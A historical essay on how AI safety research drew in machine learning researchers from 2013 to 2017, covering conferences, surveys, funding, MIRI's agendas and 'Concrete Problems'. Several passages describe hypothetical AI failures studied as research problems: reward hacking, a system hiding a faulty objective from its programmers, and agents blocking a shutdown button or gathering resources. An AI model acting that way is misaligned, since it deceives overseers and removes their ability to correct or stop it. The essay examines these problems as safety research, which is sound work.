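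Amodei gave a short talk connecting "Concrete Problems" to games in OpenAI's Universe. His slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), include videos for three of the five problems: reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. He also joined Yudkowsky, Leike, Liang and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler on a panel about what could go wrong with general AI.

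People funded by FLI gave all 18 technical talks, at a workshop FLI had organised for them. The talks are good evidence of how far the funded work had come, but they only weakly suggest that people without FLI funding were interested. The main conference's programme resembled San Juan's, with sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence and law, but added a panel on the technical research agenda.

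Signatures again came quickly. The conference produced 23 principles for beneficial AI, and CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January.

### What most researchers thought

Conferences attract people who are already interested. To get a view of the whole field, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded.

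The survey quoted Russell's argument about capable systems with badly specified goals, then asked respondents what they thought of the problem. It asked separately how much society should prioritise AI safety research.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | No: 30%. Moderately important: 31%. Very important: 34%. Among the most important in the field: 5% |
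| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Less: 63%. Equally: 28%. More: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Easier: 26%. Equally: 42%. Harder: 33% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Less than now: 11%. The same: 41%. More: 47% |

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace read the answers as broad support for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. This is fair for the premises, since the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. It is less fair for the conclusions. Although 70% considered the problem at least moderately important, 63% thought other problems were more valuable to work on, and a researcher could hold both views without ever working on safety.

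The support for more safety research is also hard to interpret, because the survey's definition included making algorithms easier to understand and studying how policy could maximise AI's public benefits. Someone could want more of both without worrying about superintelligence. Respondents also answered a question about what people misunderstand when they worry about AI's future risks. Of the 74 who described a misunderstanding, 11 mentioned the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them.

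Grace and colleagues did not mention the subject in the invitation, so people with strong views on AI risk had no special reason to take part. A sample of non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,740 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Grace and colleagues considered the differences between the two groups small, but the results may represent senior researchers less well. Each respondent also received a random subset of the questions, so each percentage is based on fewer than 352 people.

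The survey closed a week after "Concrete Problems" appeared, so it mostly measured opinion before the paper could have had any effect. Many researchers already accepted by then that the problem was real.

Notes from two meetings are less favourable. Carnegie Mellon University and the White House held a workshop on AI safety on 27 and 28 June 2016, one of four meetings Conn watched that summer. A participant who was worried about long-term risk wrote afterwards that most speakers wanted reliable cars and medical systems, partly because an accident might frighten the public and lead to cuts in research funding. The audience was amused when Horvitz mentioned superintelligence.

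In 2018 a safety researcher attended a conference in Prague for people trying to build human-level AI. After dozens of conversations, the safety researcher concluded that most attendees thought ordinary engineering caution would be enough. The one exception was a researcher who asked whether to publish an idea that might be dangerous.

Each account is one person's impression, and both writers were probably quick to notice indifference. The Prague conference was not a typical machine learning meeting. Still, both accounts are consistent with the survey, because someone who agrees on a questionnaire that a problem is important may never mention it at work.

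### Did machine learning researchers cause the growth?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The open letter, the FLI grants and OpenAI all came earlier, so the match can't explain them. It may have made later hiring easier, but it doesn't seem to have convinced researchers that human-level AI was close. The survey began seven weeks after the match, and its median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2057, later than the dates of 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. Part of the difference comes from the survey's stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

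The general boom in machine learning is a more likely cause of the growth in engagement. In the survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first half. The boom gave companies the money to employ safety researchers, and Selman thought it also changed many minds about the risk.

But spending on safety grew faster than spending on AI as a whole. It grew by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* provisionally puts investment in AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, growing by around 50% a year. The US National Science Foundation's funding for the area that includes AI grew by about 9% a year over two decades, and hardly at all between 2015 and 2016. Unless investment in start-ups grew much faster than usual, safety spending rose by about two thirds relative to it from 2014 to 2016, which equal growth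 across the field would not explain.

Safety was still a tiny field. For every dollar spent on it in 2016, investors put about $760 into AI start-ups. The table shows 10 to 14 researchers, whereas Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people from just two conferences. Growth rates can also easily look high from such a low starting point, since five new researchers would have doubled the field of 2014.

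New money clearly mattered. In Farquhar's breakdown, spending on technical safety research at universities rose from nothing in 2014 and 2015 to $1.22 million in 2016, most of it from FLI's grants. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not have announced the Berkeley centre without substantial new funding. But researchers also helped attract the money. Musk had cited their support, and Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his reputation in the field, so it is difficult to say how much either the money or the researchers would have achieved alone.

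Some observers gave most of the credit to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, recalled Yudkowsky's complaint in 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the risk. By 2016 one of MIRI's talks was hard to distinguish from a safety talk by someone with mainstream AI affiliations, and Peter thought the book had set off much of the change. The book's timing fits, but it came out only about six months before the San Juan conference, which is too close to separate their effects by date.

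Delays between awarding and spending grants make these comparisons harder. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grant winners spent none of their money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016, because universities take months to pass grants on. Most of the growth in 2016 therefore came from decisions made before "Concrete Problems" appeared, and the paper's effect on spending would show up mainly in later years.

The best evidence for the influence of machine learning researchers is that spending on technical safety research grew faster than spending on strategy, which needs no machine learning. From 2014 to 2016, technical spending rose almost fivefold, from $0.95 million to $4.66 million, while strategy spending nearly doubled. Universities and companies accounted for about three quarters of the technical increase, and non-profits such as MIRI for the rest. However, high salaries exaggerate the companies'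 share, and FLI chose to put most of its research money into technical projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the researchers' influence either.

The machine learning researchers' contribution is clearest in the published experiments. Organisers and donors could arrange a conference and fund grants without knowing how to train a deep network, but the preference experiment required that skill. Christiano, a theorist, ran it with colleagues who had it.

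## Which barrier had been holding engagement back?

The preference experiment needed machine learning skill, but a shortage of that skill may not have kept the two groups apart before 2015. At least seven obstacles could have done so. The table gives the case for each and the evidence we would expect if it was the barrier holding engagement back.

| Possible barrier | The case for it | What one would expect to see |
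|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking unserious | Talk of AI takeover could cost a researcher the respect of the people who review papers and fill jobs | Researchers speak up as soon as respected colleagues do |
| Lack of money | Ordinary science funders had no programme for the subject | New money is enough to produce new research |
| No problems in machine learning terms | A researcher can't begin without an experiment to run | Research follows a good list of problems, whoever writes it |
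| Few people who knew both fields | Somebody has to understand the worry well enough to turn it into an experiment | The same few names appear in project after project |
| No posts or computers in laboratories | Deep learning research takes costly machines and full-time work | Research begins once laboratories hire |
| Doubt that deep learning leads to general AI | Nobody needs to prepare for a machine that is centuries away | Researchers join after changing their forecasts |
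| The AI risk thinkers' preference for theory | MIRI offered logic problems to people who train networks | Researchers take up MIRI's less theoretical problems |

### How Karnofsky read the experts' silence

All seven explanations assume that researchers would have taken part if nothing had stopped them. But they might have known the argument well and rejected it for good reasons, in which case there was no barrier to remove.

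Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, believed something like this for years. In 2016 he explained why he no longer did, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard about AI risk in 2007, he found the subject fascinating and saw no particular reason to assume that a powerful AI would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He assumed that every important subject has experts somewhere, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to spell out.

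By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the counterargument to MIRI's worry about AI systems that act as agents and pursue goals in the world. He expected people to build tools instead, like mapping software that suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. None of the MIRI supporters he asked could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely, while friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool intuitive. That year he published a long critique of MIRI that made this argument and also cited the institute's lack of endorsements and achievements.

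Experts' silence counts against an argument only if those who had heard it and found it sound would have spoken up. Karnofsky began to doubt that they would in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the risk. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was now that action was lacking even though it had a reasonable chance of helping.

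The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind further. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. No AI researcher he came across made the argument about tools that he had made. His friends in the field also had the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have rejected them years earlier.

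Reports from the San Juan conference convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had once assumed did not exist, though he didn't read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He now thought engagement had been held back because no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise". The risk mixes technical and social questions, doesn't match any recognisable near-term problem, and doesn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science, so it was nobody's job to have an opinion on it.

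This account has weaknesses. Karnofsky relied on friends, not a survey, to learn what most researchers thought. He had also grown closer to the effective altruism movement over the same years, which he says made him more receptive. The AAAI panel of 2009 is a partial exception to his explanation, because its members had discussed the risk for months and remained sceptical. In the account's favour, he was correcting a mistake he had made in public, and he had predicted the opposite of what he found. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had also met this lack of interest. According to MIRI's notes of his January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, researchers didn't want to spend time on arguments about something that would not affect their lives in the next five years.

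### Overpopulation on Mars

Some machine learning researchers did give reasons for dismissing the risk, and Andrew Ng's are the best known. In an interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people have colonised the planet. He also pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. He concluded that the human brain must learn in a very different way.

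Ng kept using the comparison. In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one (Fortune (2016)). A year later he said that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, and that hype about evil AI was covering up the much more serious issue of job losses (Stanford GSB (2017)).

Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI being evil or sentient, so the remarks about evil and sentience miss it. The remark about timing is relevant. If general AI is centuries away, most safety research done now will be wasted, and a researcher who believes this has a good reason to work on something else. But a long timeline is no reason to think that a very capable system with a bad objective would be safe.

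Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser a different explanation. He said academics work on the next difficulty in front of them, and would do so whether AI was 30 years away or 100. They often agree that a problem is important but leave it alone until the tools to solve it exist. He advised MIRI to stop arguing about the long term and show researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty". He also noticed that one of the first things on MIRI's website was a thesis he disagreed with, even though he thought safety was very important. In his view, people could work on safety without accepting that thesis.

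### Reputation, money, machines and forecasts

Fear of looking unserious explains the signatures well. People rarely change their minds about a difficult subject in six days, but they can learn in that time that it is safe to agree in public. Reputation still mattered a year later, when Olah spent a long time talking to colleagues at Google Brain before "Concrete Problems" could appear. But the fear may never have kept anyone from signing something so mild. Nobody had circulated a similar letter in 2012, so we can't tell whether researchers would have refused to sign one then.

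Money was short in the spring of 2015, when nearly 300 applicants asked FLI for about 15 times as much as it awarded. But only one of the 37 winning projects had deep learning in its title, so money alone was not enough to start the kind of research that Christiano and Amodei did two years later.

A lack of safety jobs and computers explains less than one might expect. None of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems" had a full-time safety job at a machine learning laboratory, and Amodei moved to OpenAI only after the paper came out. The preference experiment came from people who had such jobs, but repeating one of its Atari runs would have cost about $60, which MIRI could have afforded many times over. That figure excludes the failed attempts before a successful run and the salaries of people who know how to fix them. The laboratories probably contributed more through their skilled staff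 than through their computers.

Of the possible barriers, researchers' forecasts fit the evidence worst. Engagement grew in 2015 and 2016 while the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey still put human-level AI decades away. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun could sign the letter without changing their forecasts, and "Concrete Problems" did not require anyone to change theirs.

MIRI's staff did change their forecasts. They had long avoided assuming that advanced AI would resemble existing systems. In May 2016 MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor announced a new programme for the case where it did, because deep learning had shown that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general (MIRI 2016). By the following spring senior staff expected general AI sooner than they had before, partly because of AlphaGo, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). New beliefs about deep learning therefore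 did more to draw AI risk thinkers to machine learning than to interest machine learning researchers in AI risk.

### The cost of preferring theory

Before 2015, MIRI made little use of an easier argument it had available. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt, who had just recommended much the same approach, that he had once drafted an article about "trustworthy autonomous programs" presenting safety as a matter of avoiding unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser said some people had been unenthusiastic about the draft because they expected it to lead researchers to work on things that were barely valuable.

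The topics in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) allow a rough test of whether this preference mattered. There were six:

- corrigibility, or getting a system to accept correction;
- teaching a system human values;
- idealised decision theory;
- reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts;
- reliable reasoning about improved versions of oneself;
- realistic models of a world that contains the system itself.

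Russell's group at Berkeley took up two of MIRI's six topics, corrigibility and value learning. The other four won few strong advocates among AI researchers. MIRI was a small institute outside the universities, but that was true for all six topics, so its reputation can't explain why researchers wanted only two. Russell might have worked on learning human values anyway, since his proposals in San Juan came from inverse reinforcement learning, a method from his own field. Even so, the topics that spread were the ones machine learning researchers could connect to existing methods.

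### Predictions from 2013

The people who met at MIRI in October 2013 disagreed about how to recruit researchers, and later events tested their views. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Karnofsky wanted AI safety to become a field like string theory, with a large and decentralised community of brilliant academics, and told MIRI to start with people in Steinhardt's part of computer science.

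They also disagreed about how finished a problem had to be before anyone else could work on it. Amodei said that a description in ordinary English was enough, because academics are smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of each problem first. He valued the Löbian obstacle mainly because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, though he told the others that it might not be a real obstacle to building AI (MIRI). Steinhardt, who usually sided with Amodei, conceded that a nearly finished paper would persuade more people to work on a problem.

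Two later documents provide a test of this. The research priorities that Russell and colleagues published in January 2015 described many problems in plain English but suggested few experiments, and little deep learning research followed. "Concrete Problems" was also mostly in plain English, but it suggested a first experiment for each problem, and the next year DeepMind built nine small worlds for similar experiments. So Amodei was closer to the truth, although researchers seem to have needed a first experiment as well as a description. Google's name on "Concrete Problems" may also have helped.

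One of Yudkowsky's forecasts did badly. Steinhardt argued that companies would have to learn to give AI systems complicated goals long before those systems became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. The preference experiment appeared less than four years later, and Amodei, who was also at the table, had helped write it. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he had meant something much harder than a backflip, namely a rule that lets a system work out what people value at a human level of abstraction and that survives when the system rewrites itself.

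The 2013 transcript also complicates the idea that nobody knew both fields. Steinhardt and Amodei were present, and Christiano was already developing a result on probability and logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. Half of the people who later wrote "Concrete Problems" therefore knew MIRI's arguments almost three years before the paper. But Amodei was still a biophysicist and Christiano was working on logic. They were concerned about AI risk before they had experience in machine learning, which no conference or grant could have given them quickly.

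### MIRI's machine learning agenda

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the summer of 2016. A month after "Concrete Problems", four MIRI researchers, Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, set out eight problems for machine learning research in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). Taylor had listed the same eight problems in the May announcement, seven weeks before the Google paper appeared, so the MIRI paper was not a reply to it. The announcement also thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussing the problems.

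| Problem | Example | Closest problem in "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing ambiguity | A network has seen tanks only under cloud and empty fields only in sunshine; it should ask about a tank in sunshine | Distributional shift |
| Imitating people | A system that learns by fooling a checker copies only what the checker can detect | None |
| Informed oversight | A system that writes stories also reports whether it plagiarised them | Scalable oversight |
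| Goals about the world | There should be a strawberry in the room, not just on the camera | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | A system asked for burritos should not save money by making tiny ones | None |
| Measuring impact | A system should build a house without tearing down the neighbours' for materials | Side effects |
| Mild optimisation | A system should stop when it has done the job well enough | None |
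| Removing harmful incentives | A system should have no reason to gather resources or prevent its own shutdown | None |

Half of the list overlaps with "Concrete Problems", and Taylor and colleagues said that the technical challenge of distributional shift was the same. But they set a higher standard for solutions. They wanted guarantees, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, because a small mistake in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic. They also rejected any solution that depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy, because solutions would have to work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. They described, among other dangers, a system that has a faulty objective, understands that its programmers would want to repair it, and so has an incentive to hide the fault. Amodei and colleagues discussed similar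 failures but were willing to start with simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) attributed the difference to two principles for choosing where to start. "Concrete Problems" began with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because those are the easiest to connect to other researchers' work. MIRI's older, theoretical agenda began with the least understood problems, because those probably need the most work and are most likely to change how people see the rest. The new agenda fell in between. MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on it, with Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch spending most of their time on it for at least a year.

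The agenda did not last much longer. Critch began a two-year stint at Russell's Berkeley centre in early 2017, as MIRI (2017) reported, and helped launch its research programme. LaVictoire and Taylor had left by July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI explained in *2017 in review* (2018) that it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. MIRI sorted most of the agenda's work into two areas, and in March 2017 Soares gave both the lowest score on his scale, predicting only limited progress.

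Lack of money did not end the agenda. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. It spent slightly less than $2.1 million, and the largest difference from its budget was due to the agenda's researchers moving on. That October it was awarded a further $3.75 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

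A list of problems in machine learning terms, or at least MIRI's list, was not enough. MIRI published it after the conference, the letter and the grants, when it had funding, but within about a year it had nobody left to lead the work. This is evidence against the view that researchers had lacked only such a list.

It is harder to say which difference mattered. Topics can't be the whole explanation, because the two agendas shared half of them, and DeepMind's gridworlds later included an off switch, a topic on MIRI's list that "Concrete Problems" mentioned only in passing. Where people worked may explain more. Amodei, Olah and Mané could talk to deep learning researchers every day and run an experiment the same week, whereas in the spring of 2017 MIRI was still looking for software engineers to test its ideas. Style probably mattered too. Taylor had described much of the planned work as high-level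 theory. A researcher can easily see whether an agent balances a pole, but not whether it will never again make a significant mistake.

The comparison is also limited because MIRI's records show what the institute did with its agenda, but not how many outsiders read the paper and used it. The two or three people who left the small team could have had personal reasons, and MIRI said they left on good terms.

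MIRI seems to have concluded that insiders were better placed to recruit. After "Concrete Problems" came out, MIRI cut back its outreach to the AI field in general and spent the time working with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### Rival readings

Soares and FLI give most of the credit to bringing people together. Soares called the San Juan conference the turning point. In the six months that followed, AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and Russell and Selman became advisers to MIRI. Better evidence of the conference's influence is that it changed the mind of Karnofsky, a funder who had publicly criticised MIRI. Open Philanthropy also thought the FLI grants had made safety research look more legitimate and necessary. Prestige explains why people became willing to be associated with the subject, but deep learning researchers whom the conference persuaded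 still had no safety experiments to run.

Amodei thought the subject had been too vague. The reception of "Concrete Problems" supports this explanation, especially the approval of a sceptic like Etzioni. Yet by July 2017 he was saying, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that there were many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

Many of the people who funded or managed the work also thought it was short of people. In 2015 MIRI already had the money for one or two more researchers and was running summer workshops to ease what Soares called its "talent bottleneck". Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre partly so that students could build careers there. But some of the shortage depended on employers' requirements. MIRI later said that it used to require new researchers to match its research taste extremely closely, and that it could relax this once it took on work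 with more programming and experiments. Few people will train for a profession with few jobs, so a shortage of people can be a result of the other barriers as well as a barrier itself.

MIRI's researchers could have drawn a less encouraging conclusion, that machine learning researchers had joined in because somebody had offered them an easier problem. An exchange at the 2013 meeting illustrates the difference. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a zero or a one every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky answered that this is a fact about the machine, not about the agent running on it. An agent that wants to build a tall stack of blocks will build less if it halts, so it has a reason to block the button or build a new machine without one. He wanted "engagement with the central difficulty,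 as opposed to cleverly dodging it somehow".

Steinhardt replied that the hard version depended on several other unsolved problems, and that it was more sensible to find one with few prerequisites and solve it. The field largely followed his advice. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents, for instance, learn as if nobody will interrupt them again. This removes the reason to resist interruption in the systems they studied, but it doesn't produce an agent that understands the button and is content to let people press it. So Yudkowsky's complaint describes much of the early work accurately, but it is a valid criticism only if the easier problems don't lead to the harder one. MIRI's own attempt to start closer to the harder problem had stalled within a year.

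Academic critics reject the idea of a barrier because it implies that engagement would have happened without one. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. They say these communities sustain the field by building a following and producing research at the same time, through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. They were describing a much larger field than existed in 2017, but the pattern is visible early on. Amodei and Steinhardt, for example, both advised Open Philanthropy and helped write the field's best-known paper.

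This is a good reason to discount the field's praise of itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt the technical claims, since anyone with a computer can check that a simulated boat goes round in circles. It also doesn't explain why people with no tie to those communities, such as most of the professors who signed the letter, came to support the research.

### Why the order of events can't settle it

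Each event helped cause the next. The letter helped Musk justify his donation, the donation paid for some of Christiano's time on "Concrete Problems", and people who had been in San Juan commented on the draft. Nobody can test whether the paper would have done as well without the conference.

A made-up example shows why we can learn so little from the order alone. Suppose that 40 researchers would work on safety if three obstacles disappeared: a bad reputation, a lack of money and a lack of problems. Each obstacle might limit how many people can work on safety, so that only the lowest limit matters. Say the bad reputation limits the number to five, the lack of money to ten and the lack of problems to 20. Or each obstacle might independently put off half of the people who remain.

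| What happens | Gates in a row | Each obstacle halves the number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Reputation improves | 10 | 10 |
| Then money arrives | 20 | 20 |
| Then someone publishes good problems | 40 | 40 |
| Someone publishes good problems and nothing else changes | 5 | 10 |

The two cases differ only in the last row, which never happened, so a historian who saw the first four rows could not tell them apart. With gates, the binding barrier is reputation at first, then money, then problems. With halving, removing any remaining barrier would help, so no single barrier is binding until the last stage.

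The events suggest, though not clearly, that different barriers held back different kinds of engagement. Signatures came first and in large numbers, then grants that deep learning researchers mostly did not win, and then a small amount of deep learning research by people who had both the training and specific problems to work on. This is roughly what we would expect if reputation limited signing, money limited grants, and a shortage of people who could turn worries about AI risk into experiments limited research. MIRI's stalled agenda also fits, since MIRI had money and problems to work on but few people to run the experiments.

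But "Concrete Problems" removed the obstacles all at once. It listed experiments to run and had the reputation of Google Brain and OpenAI behind it, and its six authors, including Amodei, were able to do the work.
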